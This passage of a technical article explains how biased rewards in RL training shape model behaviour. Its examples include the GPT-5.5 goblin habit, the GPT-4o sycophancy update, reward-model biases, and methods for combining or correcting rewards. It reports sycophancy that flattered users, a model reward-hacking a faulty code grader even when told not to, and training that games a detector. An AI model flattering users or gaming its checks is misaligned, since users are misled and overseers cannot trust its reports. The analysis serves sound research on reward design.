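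OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. That is the most likely explanation, but a second reward that favoured creatures in ordinary conversations would produce the same evidence. Ruling this out would require training the same model without the Nerdy reward, which OpenAI does not report doing.

### How the habit gets back into the training data

Transfer within one training run is only part of OpenAI's explanation. The rest is a loop with five steps:

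1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. RL makes that word more common in the outputs the model samples.
4. Developers use some of these outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on them produces the word more readily.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model by maximum likelihood on example responses, so the model copies the habits of whoever wrote them. When an earlier model wrote some of the examples, the new model also copies the habits that the earlier one learned from its rewards, even though fine-tuning itself uses no reward. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains on example responses written by people or existing models.

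A hypothetical example shows how the habit grows from one model to the next. Suppose people use a word in 0.1% of their responses, and RL multiplies its odds by four. The first model then uses it in 0.4% of responses. If half of the second model's training examples come from the first model and the rest from people, the second model starts at 0.25% and reaches 1.0% after RL. A third model built the same way starts at 0.55% and reaches 2.2%. With the same reward but no reused outputs, every model would have stopped at 0.4%. If the developer now drops the reward but keeps reusing outputs, the habit fades gradually, with the next two models using the word in about 1.1% and 0.6% of responses.

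OpenAI acted on both parts of the loop by retiring the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removing the reward that favoured creatures, and filtering training data containing the creature words. GPT-5.4 then used those words less often, but the drop is not evidence that the model had changed. Nerdy responses had contained two thirds of the goblin mentions, so retiring the personality would lower the count even if the model's parameters stayed the same.

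GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though the Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, and a search of its supervised data found many examples with these words. The supervised data could explain the increase on their own if they included Nerdy outputs without the Nerdy prompt, since the model would then learn to write that way in ordinary conversations. The Nerdy reward may also still have been part of GPT-5.5's RL, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether it was.

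Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in Codex immediately noticed the goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to the system prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and prohibited the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction suppresses the habit but leaves it in the model's parameters. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins.

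### What outsiders could check

The public learned of the instruction shortly before OpenAI explained it, and people outside the company began testing the models. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked five GPT models several questions, with ten samples per question. GPT-5.5 never mentioned a goblin when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post presented the results as evidence against RL as the cause.

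Ten samples are too few to support that conclusion, because they would often contain no goblins even if the model used the word in one response out of ten. Several of the other questions called for a single word, such as a creature beginning with G, so they couldn't reveal a habit of using goblins as metaphors. Still, a word may remain rare after a large relative increase, and OpenAI's account includes almost no absolute rates.

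Arena, a platform on which people compare chat models, provides better outside evidence that the increase was real. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes Arena's announcement of a plot of the words "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" in the outputs of successive GPT models, which Arena runs without any instruction against mentioning creatures. The plot doesn't show what caused the increase.

### Training small models to mention goblins

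Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, supplied some of the missing controls. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on responses that all mentioned a goblin. They kept the responses the same each time but varied the system prompt used in training. They then counted goblin mentions under the training prompt and under other prompts.

When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit of mentioning goblins spread to other prompts. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of responses under the training prompt and in an average of 39.4% under others, while Llama did so in 60.1% and 50.5%. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher than under others. Across 120 fine-tuned models and four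 habits, a habit tended to spread less when the training prompt moved the model's internal activity further from its default state. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

At first sight this counts against OpenAI's explanation, since a reward confined to the Nerdy prompt should have stayed fairly confined. Another of the experiments reconciles the two. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblins first without a system prompt and then under a specific one:

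| Goblin training | Mentions under the specific prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Both, in that order | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under the specific prompt alone hardly affected outputs under other prompts, but after the general training, it raised mentions under those prompts by more than 20 percentage points. If ChatGPT's general supervised data already contained goblin mentions, further Nerdy training could have spread them much more widely than in a model without the habit. The loop through the data and the transfer between prompts may therefore have reinforced each other.

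These models learned from demonstrations that always contained a goblin, a much blunter method than a reward that slightly favours one. Zhao and colleagues tested RL with a different habit. They trained Qwen on programming problems with a faulty grader, which also gave full marks if the model supplied its own test function and that function ran without an error. The training prompt described an expert Python programmer. Before training, the model never exploited the fault under any of the prompts tested. Afterwards it did so in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt, 41.8% without a system prompt, and 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to. So RL under a single prompt can change behaviour under others, at least when the training prompt is ordinary and the reward for the habit is large.

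In the goblin experiment with the "helpful assistant" prompt, Zhao and colleagues also limited the spread by adding a KL penalty that applied only to the model's behaviour without a system prompt. Mentions under other prompts fell to 4.5% for Qwen and 6.1% for Llama, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly.

### User feedback in the reward for GPT-4o

OpenAI had an earlier and more serious case in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

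OpenAI published its fuller account on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. People sometimes click thumbs-up because a response agrees with them, so the formal result on agreement with false beliefs applies here too.

A small change in the weights given to two rewards can reverse which responses the combined reward favours. Suppose the main reward favours honest responses over flattering ones by 0.2, while user feedback favours flattering ones by 0.5. With 20% of the weight on feedback, the combined reward favours honest responses by 0.06. With 40%, it favours flattering ones by 0.08.

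Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them measured flattery. A trial with a small number of users also went well. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal it had just used to train the model, so a model that had learned to please would score well on them. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

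OpenAI describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI doesn't report retraining the model without the feedback reward, and it gives no figure for how much more often the updated version agreed with users. The reward changed and flattery increased, but how much of the increase came from the feedback is unknown.

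### Length, lists and hedging

Outsiders can't examine OpenAI's rewards, but they can test public reward models for similar preferences. Some of this research covers overused words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) examine human feedback as a possible source of the overuse. Researchers have paid more attention to the preference for long or heavily formatted answers.

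Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while changing the rest as little as possible. They gave the pairs to four reward models and to three chat models acting as judges. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Human judges liked the lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For vague answers and answers full of jargon, they disagreed on more than half.

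The reward models learned from a public dataset of human choices between pairs of responses. When only one response in a pair used a list or similar structure, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can turn a moderate preference like this into a nearly uniform one, because even a slight preference decides every comparison between otherwise equal answers.

Not all recent reward models favour longer answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to a wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. An older model preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training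 data to remove the preference for length, preferred it less often when it was padded. These models had acquired a bias against length, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

The five models shared other faults. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though Fein and colleagues had kept only questions that each model got right without the suggestion. The researchers didn't train a chat model on any of these rewards, so the figures describe only the metrics.

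Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did run the training, with one of the same five reward models. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter chat model by GRPO, with a length penalty set at three strengths, including zero, and four runs at each. The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its results on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. With no penalty, confidence and accuracy remained at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the training pressure had moved from length to confidence. There may also be a simpler cause, since leaving out expressions of doubt makes a response shorter.

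## Combined and corrected rewards

The length penalty that made a chat model overconfident was the second term in a combined reward, meant to offset a bias in the first. Developers can also add another metric, penalise some other unwanted feature, or adjust the scorer. All of these methods change the score gap between outputs with and without an error, so developers can calculate when they should work.

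### When a second score cancels a bias

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two scores:

$$R(y) = w_1\,r_1(y) + w_2\,r_2(y)$$

If an error raises $r_1$ by $b$ and lowers $r_2$ by $g$, it changes the combined reward by $w_1 b - w_2 g$. The combined reward is therefore higher for the correct output only if $w_2 g$ is greater than $w_1 b$. With a smaller $w_2$, the error still raises the combined reward, though by less than it would with $r_1$ alone.

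For the woman reading, CLIPScore is 0.03 higher for the wrong caption. For the female doctor, Qiu and colleagues report a CIDEr of 0.6065 for the right caption and 0.3259 for the wrong one, a difference of 0.28 in favour of the right caption. These gaps come from different examples, so combining them only illustrates the rule. With equal weights, the summed score would be 0.25 higher for the right caption, and a CIDEr weight about 11% of CLIPScore's would be enough to cancel the bias. In the idealised example with an optimisation strength of 50, CLIPScore alone raised the error rate from 6.3% to 23%. Adding CIDEr at 11% of CLIPScore's weight would keep the rate at 6.3%, and adding it at equal weight would bring the rate close to zero.

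For a picture of a male nurse, Qiu and colleagues report a CLIPScore that is 0.042 higher for the wrong caption and a CIDEr score that is 4.0 higher for the right one (7.0 against 3.0). CIDEr would need only about 1% of CLIPScore's weight for the combined reward to be higher for the right caption. The CIDEr values are roughly ten times those for the doctor, although the captions follow the same template. This is probably because common implementations of CIDEr multiply the score by ten and the doctor example leaves this factor out. The factor doesn't change which caption CIDEr ranks higher, but in a sum it has the same effect as multiplying CIDEr's weight by ten.

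The cancellation also depends on the references. CIDEr averages over them, so if one annotator in five writes "woman" and the others write "person", the gap of 0.28 shrinks to about 0.056, which is still more than 0.03. If no annotator names the gender, CIDEr has almost no gap, and the sum keeps all of CLIPScore's bias. Annotators are most likely to write "person" when the gender is hard to see, which is also when a captioner has to guess.

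When Qiu and colleagues trained FIBER on the sum of the two metrics, there were too few errors to show whether it reduced them.

### Unequal scales

The weights in a sum don't show how much each score influences training, because a score that varies more between outputs has more influence at the same weight. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked this out for GRPO, which computes each output's advantage from the total reward. If the scores are uncorrelated and the group of sampled outputs is large, the correlation between one score and the advantage is

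$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of score $i$ and $\sigma$ is that of the total. Suppose the CLIPScores of a captioner's samples have a standard deviation of 0.05 and their CIDEr scores one of 0.5. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.995 with CIDEr and only 0.10 with CLIPScore. An unnormalised sum of the two may be fair mostly because CLIPScore hardly affects it.

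The result is much worse if the faulty score has the larger spread. Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, rewarding them with the sum of BLEURT and jReadability, a measure of Japanese readability. A model built on Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese at all. In one example, it returned a simplified version of the English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. A real translation scored 0.40 and 0.69.

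The rule for weighted sums explains this failure. Readability scores the untranslated English sentence 0.59 higher than the translation, while BLEURT scores the translation only 0.12 higher. BLEURT would have needed about five times the weight of readability to give the translation the higher combined reward.

Their remedy is to normalise each score separately within the group of outputs before adding them:

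$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the $i$-th of the $K$ scores for output $j$, and the mean and standard deviation of score $i$ are taken over the group. Multiplying a score by ten no longer changes the advantage. If the scores are uncorrelated, each has the same correlation with the advantage, $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.71 for two scores.

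The table shows the Llama model's results on a test set of news and other texts. For the last column, the chat model GPT-4o-mini compared each translation with the base model's.

| Training | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| The same, without dividing by the spread | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
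| Each score normalised separately | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Separate normalisation also had the highest preference rate with the other two base models, at 76.8% and 88.8%. Translators trained from those two models on the plain sum still beat their base models, so an unbalanced sum doesn't always ruin the output.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation protects against GRPO's inflation of tiny gaps, but the score that varies more still dominates the total. For translation into Chinese, the Llama model trained this way did even worse than with ordinary GRPO (28.3% against 33.2%).

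### What separate normalisation does to a correction

Normalising each score prevents one from dominating the other, but it can also undo a correction that worked in the plain sum, because it divides the gap between two captions on each score by that score's standard deviation. Suppose CLIPScore rates the wrong caption 0.03 higher and CIDEr rates the right one 0.28 higher, so the plain sum favours the right caption by 0.25. If the standard deviations within the group of captions are 0.03 for CLIPScore and 0.5 for CIDEr, the gaps become 1.0 and 0.56, and the normalised sum favours the wrong caption by 0.44.

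In the earlier group of five captions, three said "woman", two said "man", and nothing else differed. Under CLIPScore, GRPO gave the wrong captions an advantage of +1.22 and the right ones −0.82. Under CIDEr, the advantages are the same with the signs reversed, however large the gap between its scores. With separate normalisation and equal weights, the two sets of advantages therefore cancel exactly and the error stays as it was, whereas a plain sum of the rewards would have reduced it. A developer who switches to separate normalisation therefore has to choose the weights again. In this example, giving CIDEr any more weight than CLIPScore would be enough to reduce the error.

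In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) arrived at almost the same method for a different reason. They consider two outputs and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If one output earns neither reward, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Normalising the rewards separately gives it twice as large an advantage for earning both as for earning one. GDPO then normalises the totals over the whole batch, which keeps the size of the updates stable as developers add rewards.

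They also claim that GDPO provides a training signal when all outputs have the same total reward but earned it differently, such as when two outputs earn only the first reward and another earns only the second. Each reward does have non-zero advantages in that case, but with equal weights they cancel, as they do for the five captions. GDPO distinguishes more cases than GRPO, but it doesn't resolve a direct conflict between two equally weighted rewards.

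Liu, Dong and colleagues found that, compared with GRPO, GDPO improved accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another, and kept more responses short. In five runs of a model learning to use software tools, GDPO also scored higher on both correct calls and correct format. *APE* (2026), a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, uses GDPO in place of GRPO when it has several rewards.

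Equal influence is not always desirable, though. In a simulation by Ichihara and colleagues, normalisation reduced the influence of the score with the largest spread, which was mostly random noise. But normalisation also enlarges the differences in a score that barely varies within a group, and those differences may also be noise, or bias.

### Conditions instead of weights

Weights have another limitation. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that if one reward is much easier to raise than another, the model often concentrates on the easy one even when the other has more weight. They recommend paying the easier reward only when the more important one reaches a threshold:

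$$r_{\text{easy}}' = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{important}} \geq t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Models trained with this condition did better on the important goal than models trained with a larger weight on that goal. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one score can make up for any loss on another. Under the condition, an output that misses the threshold gets none of the easy reward, however high its score. The language check that fixed the translator trained on MetricX worked similarly.

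For captions, a developer could use CLIPScore as the reward only if the gender word agrees with the references. A high CLIPScore could then no longer compensate for a wrong word, provided that the scores are positive. CLIPScore could still favour "man" for pictures whose references don't mention gender, because there would be no gender word to check against.

### Ensembles and shared faults

Combining metrics can also improve their agreement with people. Qiu and colleagues found that the sum of CLIPScore and CIDEr had a correlation of 53.8 with expert grades on Flickr8K-Expert, compared with 51.5 for CLIPScore and 43.9 for CIDEr. Adding SPICE to CLIPScore gave 55.1, but adding BLEU-4 gave 51.3, slightly less than CLIPScore alone.

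Berger and colleagues did this more systematically. They used human ratings of captions to select nine metrics and fit a weight for each, then tested the combination on five sets of ratings. It matched human ratings better than any single metric on all five, by 0.2 to 2.1 points. On pairs of machine-written captions and corrected versions, it scored the corrected caption higher 81.4% of the time, hardly more often than CLIPScore (80.8%).

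A combination of the five most popular metrics did less well, with a correlation of 43.7 on Flickr8K-Expert, compared with 44.9 for SPICE alone. When Berger and colleagues grouped 20 metrics by how similarly they score captions, these five all fell into the same group. Averaging removes only mistakes that differ from metric to metric, so any mistake these five share remains.

In RL, averaging metrics can give a shared bias more influence. Suppose four metrics all score the wrong caption 0.03 higher, and each has independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. When the metrics are averaged, the random errors partly cancel and their standard deviation falls to 0.05, but the gap stays at 0.03. If the captions are otherwise equally good, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the bias affects each update about twice as much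 as it would with a single metric.

HPSv2.1, HPSv3, PickScore and MPS all scored faces higher when Mannering and colleagues edited them to look more attractive. A developer of an image generator who averaged the four scores might get a better measure of picture quality, but the average would still be higher for more attractive faces.

The weights that best predict human ratings may also be wrong for correcting a bias. In the combination by Berger and colleagues, CIDEr has a weight of −0.15. They attribute negative weights to overlap between the metrics, which is harmless in a regression. Used as a reward, however, this combination would give a captioner a higher score for lowering CIDEr whenever the other scores stayed the same, although CIDEr is the metric that corrected CLIPScore's gender bias. They also left metrics of social bias out of the selection because the human ratings don't capture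 bias. High agreement with human ratings is therefore no evidence that a combined reward is fair, and developers need to run the paired tests on the combination itself.

### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

If no available metric has a gap in the right direction, a developer can create one by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward of every output with the unwanted feature. This is also a combined reward, with the second score coming from a detector that outputs 1 when the feature is present and 0 otherwise. If the penalty is too small, training still amplifies the feature somewhat, and if it is too large, the model sacrifices other qualities to avoid the feature.

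Shapira and colleagues derived the exact size for training with a KL penalty. Their corrected reward is $r(y) - \lambda A(y)$, where $A(y)$ is the detector's output and

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

As before, $\beta$ is the optimisation strength, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ over the base model's outputs with and without the feature. Training makes the feature more common exactly when $m_1 > m_0$. Subtracting $\lambda$ from the reward of outputs with the feature divides $m_1$ by $e^{\beta\lambda}$, and the formula gives the $\lambda$ that makes the result equal $m_0$. The logarithm converts the ratio of the averages into an exponent, and dividing by $\beta$ converts that exponent into units of reward. Taking the maximum with zero removes the penalty when training would make the feature rarer anyway.

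If an error always adds 0.03 to the reward of otherwise identical captions, then $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.03\beta}$, and the necessary penalty $\lambda$ equals the score gap of 0.03 at every optimisation strength. When rewards vary within the two groups, the penalty can differ greatly from the average gap. In the earlier example, outputs with the feature always scored 1, while 10% of those without it scored 3 and the rest scored 0, so the average gap is 0.7. At $\beta = 0.5$, $m_1$ is 1.65 and $m_0$ is 1.35, so the necessary penalty is $2 \times \log(1.65/1.35)$, or about 0.40. At $\beta = 1$ it is zero, because the few outputs that score 3 already make the feature less common without a penalty.

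This penalty preserves as much as possible of what training on the original reward achieves. Among models in which the feature is no more common than in the base model, the optimum under the corrected reward has the smallest KL divergence from the model that ordinary training would produce. The penalty doesn't remove errors that the base model already makes, so in the FIBER example the rate would stay at 6.3%. Halving that rate at $\beta = 50$ would take a penalty of about 0.045 instead of 0.03.

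The formula also gives a different penalty for every input, which takes a lot of computation and may not work for new inputs. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a single penalty that keeps the average rate from rising, but the rate can still rise for some inputs. For the captioner with a gap of +0.03 on half the pictures and −0.03 on the other half, a single penalty of 0.016 at $\beta = 50$ keeps the overall error rate at 6.3%. The rate rises to 11.9% in the half where the metric favours the error and falls to 0.7% in the other. If the first half showed women and the second showed men, nearly all the errors would be on pictures of women.

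### What happens if the detector misses some errors

The correction depends on the detector, for which Shapira and colleagues suggest a chat model as judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe that reads the feature from the model's internal activity. They warn that any such detector makes mistakes, which training against it may exploit. With sycophancy, for example, it's hard to distinguish a neutral reply from one that gently agrees.

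For example, suppose a detector catches 90% of gender errors and never flags a correct caption, and the penalty of 0.03 applies only to the errors it catches. Suppose also that the captioner starts with errors in 6.3% of its captions. At $\beta = 50$, the odds of a missed error relative to a correct caption still grow by a factor of 4.5.

| β | True error rate | Rate according to the detector |
|---|---|---|
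| Before training | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| 50 | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 16.4% | 5.1% |

According to the detector, the correction has worked slightly better than intended, but the true rate has more than doubled at the higher strength. Evaluating the trained model requires a different detector or human judges, for the same reason that judging a trained generator requires a held-out metric.

The penalty formula is still theoretical because Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman that reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. That result supports penalties in general, but no one has tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training.

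### Repairing the scorer

Mannering and colleagues tried to remove the preference for attractive faces from four reward models, again by adjusting their scores. Their corrected score is

$$\hat{S} = S + b_0 A + b_1$$

where $S$ is the original score, $A$ is a network's estimate of how attractive the face is, and $b_0$ and $b_1$ are two fitted numbers. With a negative $b_0$, this is a penalty that grows with attractiveness. They chose the numbers by minimising

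$$\|S - \hat{S}\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat{S})$$

The squared term keeps the corrected scores close to the originals. The other term is the mutual information between attractiveness and the corrected score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The weight $\lambda$, unrelated to the penalty above, controls the trade-off between the two terms.

They generated 10,000 pictures with each of five image generators. For each generator, they fitted the correction on 1,000 pictures and tested it on the remaining 9,000, using prompts that didn't mention attractiveness. With Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across the 20 combinations of reward model and generator, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

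The correction takes little work because it leaves the reward model unchanged, but these tests measured only the scores of finished pictures. Training on the corrected score would raise new problems. The correction is fitted to a particular generator's current pictures, which RL would change. RL could also find faces that look attractive to people but not to the network that estimates $A$. If attractive faces in these pictures also tend to be better drawn, the correction removes some of the reward for good drawing. And a low correlation over a whole collection doesn't guarantee that the highest-scoring pictures, which matter most under strong optimisation, are free of the bias.

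Changing the prompt given to the reward model is even simpler. When Mannering and colleagues replaced "a photo of a face" with a language model's detailed description of each picture, the correlation between reward and attractiveness tended to shrink. It disappeared for ImageReward, but some of it remained for the other reward models.

### Paying for variety

Other researchers keep the same scorer but change the objective to reward varied outputs. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues propose a method called DRIFT. It samples twice as many pictures as it needs for each prompt and trains on a subset with similar rewards, adds random noise to the prompt's internal representation, and gives a bonus reward to pictures that differ from the others in their group.

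Training can exploit the bonus too, since a distorted picture also differs from the others, so DRIFT caps it. DRIFT also normalises the bonus and the main reward separately, because the scale of the main reward changes during training while the scale of the bonus hardly changes.

The bonus changes which generator is best, although the method comes with a proof that it does not. By the researchers' own calculation, the bonus over a whole generation adds up to the variety score of the finished picture. Because that score differs from picture to picture, it affects which generator earns the most reward, as it must if the bonus is to preserve variety.

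They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on PickScore, scaled to between 0 and 1. During training, the bonus came from DreamSim, which compares pictures by visual similarity. They held out the CLIP measure and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different pictures.

| Training | Reward | DreamSim variety | CLIP variety | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 79.0 |
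| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 43.7 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 44.9 |

DRIFT has the highest reward and more variety than GRPO on every measure. It recovers about half of GRPO's lost variety on DreamSim, but only about a fifth on the two held-out measures. Its Vendi score is barely higher than that of GRPO with a KL penalty. It also needs extra computation for the additional pictures and for comparing them.

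DRIFT does not correct a bias in the reward itself. It raised PickScore far more than GRPO did, so it may also have increased whatever PickScore wrongly favours. More varied backgrounds and poses would raise the variety measures even if every face became younger and more attractive.

### Paying for each group

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, by Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, specifies which kinds of variety count. The developer lists the categories that should appear, and a scorer rates how well each picture represents each category. The objective then applies to a set of $k$ pictures for the same prompt:

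$$G_k = \sum_{d=1}^{D} w_d \max_{i \le k} r_d(x_i)$$

Here $D$ is the number of categories, $w_d$ is the weight of category $d$, and $r_d(x_i)$ is picture $x_i$'s score in that category. Only the highest-scoring picture in each category counts toward the reward. Once the set contains a convincing picture of a white doctor, another one adds nothing, but the first picture of a Black doctor adds a great deal.

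If each picture belongs to exactly one category, and category $d$ has probability $q_d$, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[G_k] = \sum_{d} w_d \big[1 - (1 - q_d)^k\big]$$

The bracket is the probability that the category appears at least once among the $k$ pictures. Its slope, $k(1 - q_d)^{k-1}$, measures how much the objective gains when a category becomes slightly more likely. With five pictures, the slope is 0.008 for a category with a probability of 80% and 4.1 for one with 5%. Training therefore shifts probability towards rare categories, and with equal weights the optimum without a KL penalty makes all categories equally common. With $k = 1$ the expected value is constant, so it does not cause this shift.

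Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five categories of perceived race, using CLIP as the scorer. They tested it on 200 occupation prompts and measured balance with a score that is 1 if all groups are equally common and 0 if only one appears. Two of the classifiers in the table, Qwen2.5-VL and FairFace, were not used in training.

| Training | Balance by CLIP | By Qwen2.5-VL | By FairFace | PickScore |
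|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.784 |
| RL, each picture scored alone | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.769 |
| RL, credit based on group counts | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.784 |
| Multi-axis Max@K | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.793 |

Balance improved according to all three classifiers, and PickScore didn't fall. Since the held-out classifiers also showed the improvement, the generator probably didn't merely exploit CLIP. But when the researchers increased $k$ beyond five, the CLIP score kept rising while the other two levelled off, so more optimisation would probably have improved only the CLIP score.

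The balance score pools pictures from all prompts, and the improvement for single prompts is smaller. All five groups appeared among 16 pictures for the same occupation for 19% of prompts, up from 9% for the base model. With a perfectly balanced generator, all five would appear for 86%.

The method needs more than $k$ pictures per prompt for each update, and $k$ should be at least the number of categories, so a longer list of categories requires more pictures. It also can't introduce a group that the base model never produces. On FLUX.1-dev, where each update used an eighth as many pictures, balance as measured by FairFace rose less, from 0.39 to 0.58.

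In these experiments, the category scores replaced the usual quality reward. A developer who wants both would have to combine them. Onoda and colleagues did this only in a test with colours, where they multiplied each colour's score by PickScore. The average best score per colour rose from 0.24 to 0.37. Because the scores are multiplied, a picture with a very low PickScore gets a low reward however well it matches a colour. But if PickScore gives higher scores to attractive people, multiplying by it would still favour pictures of the most attractive people within each group.
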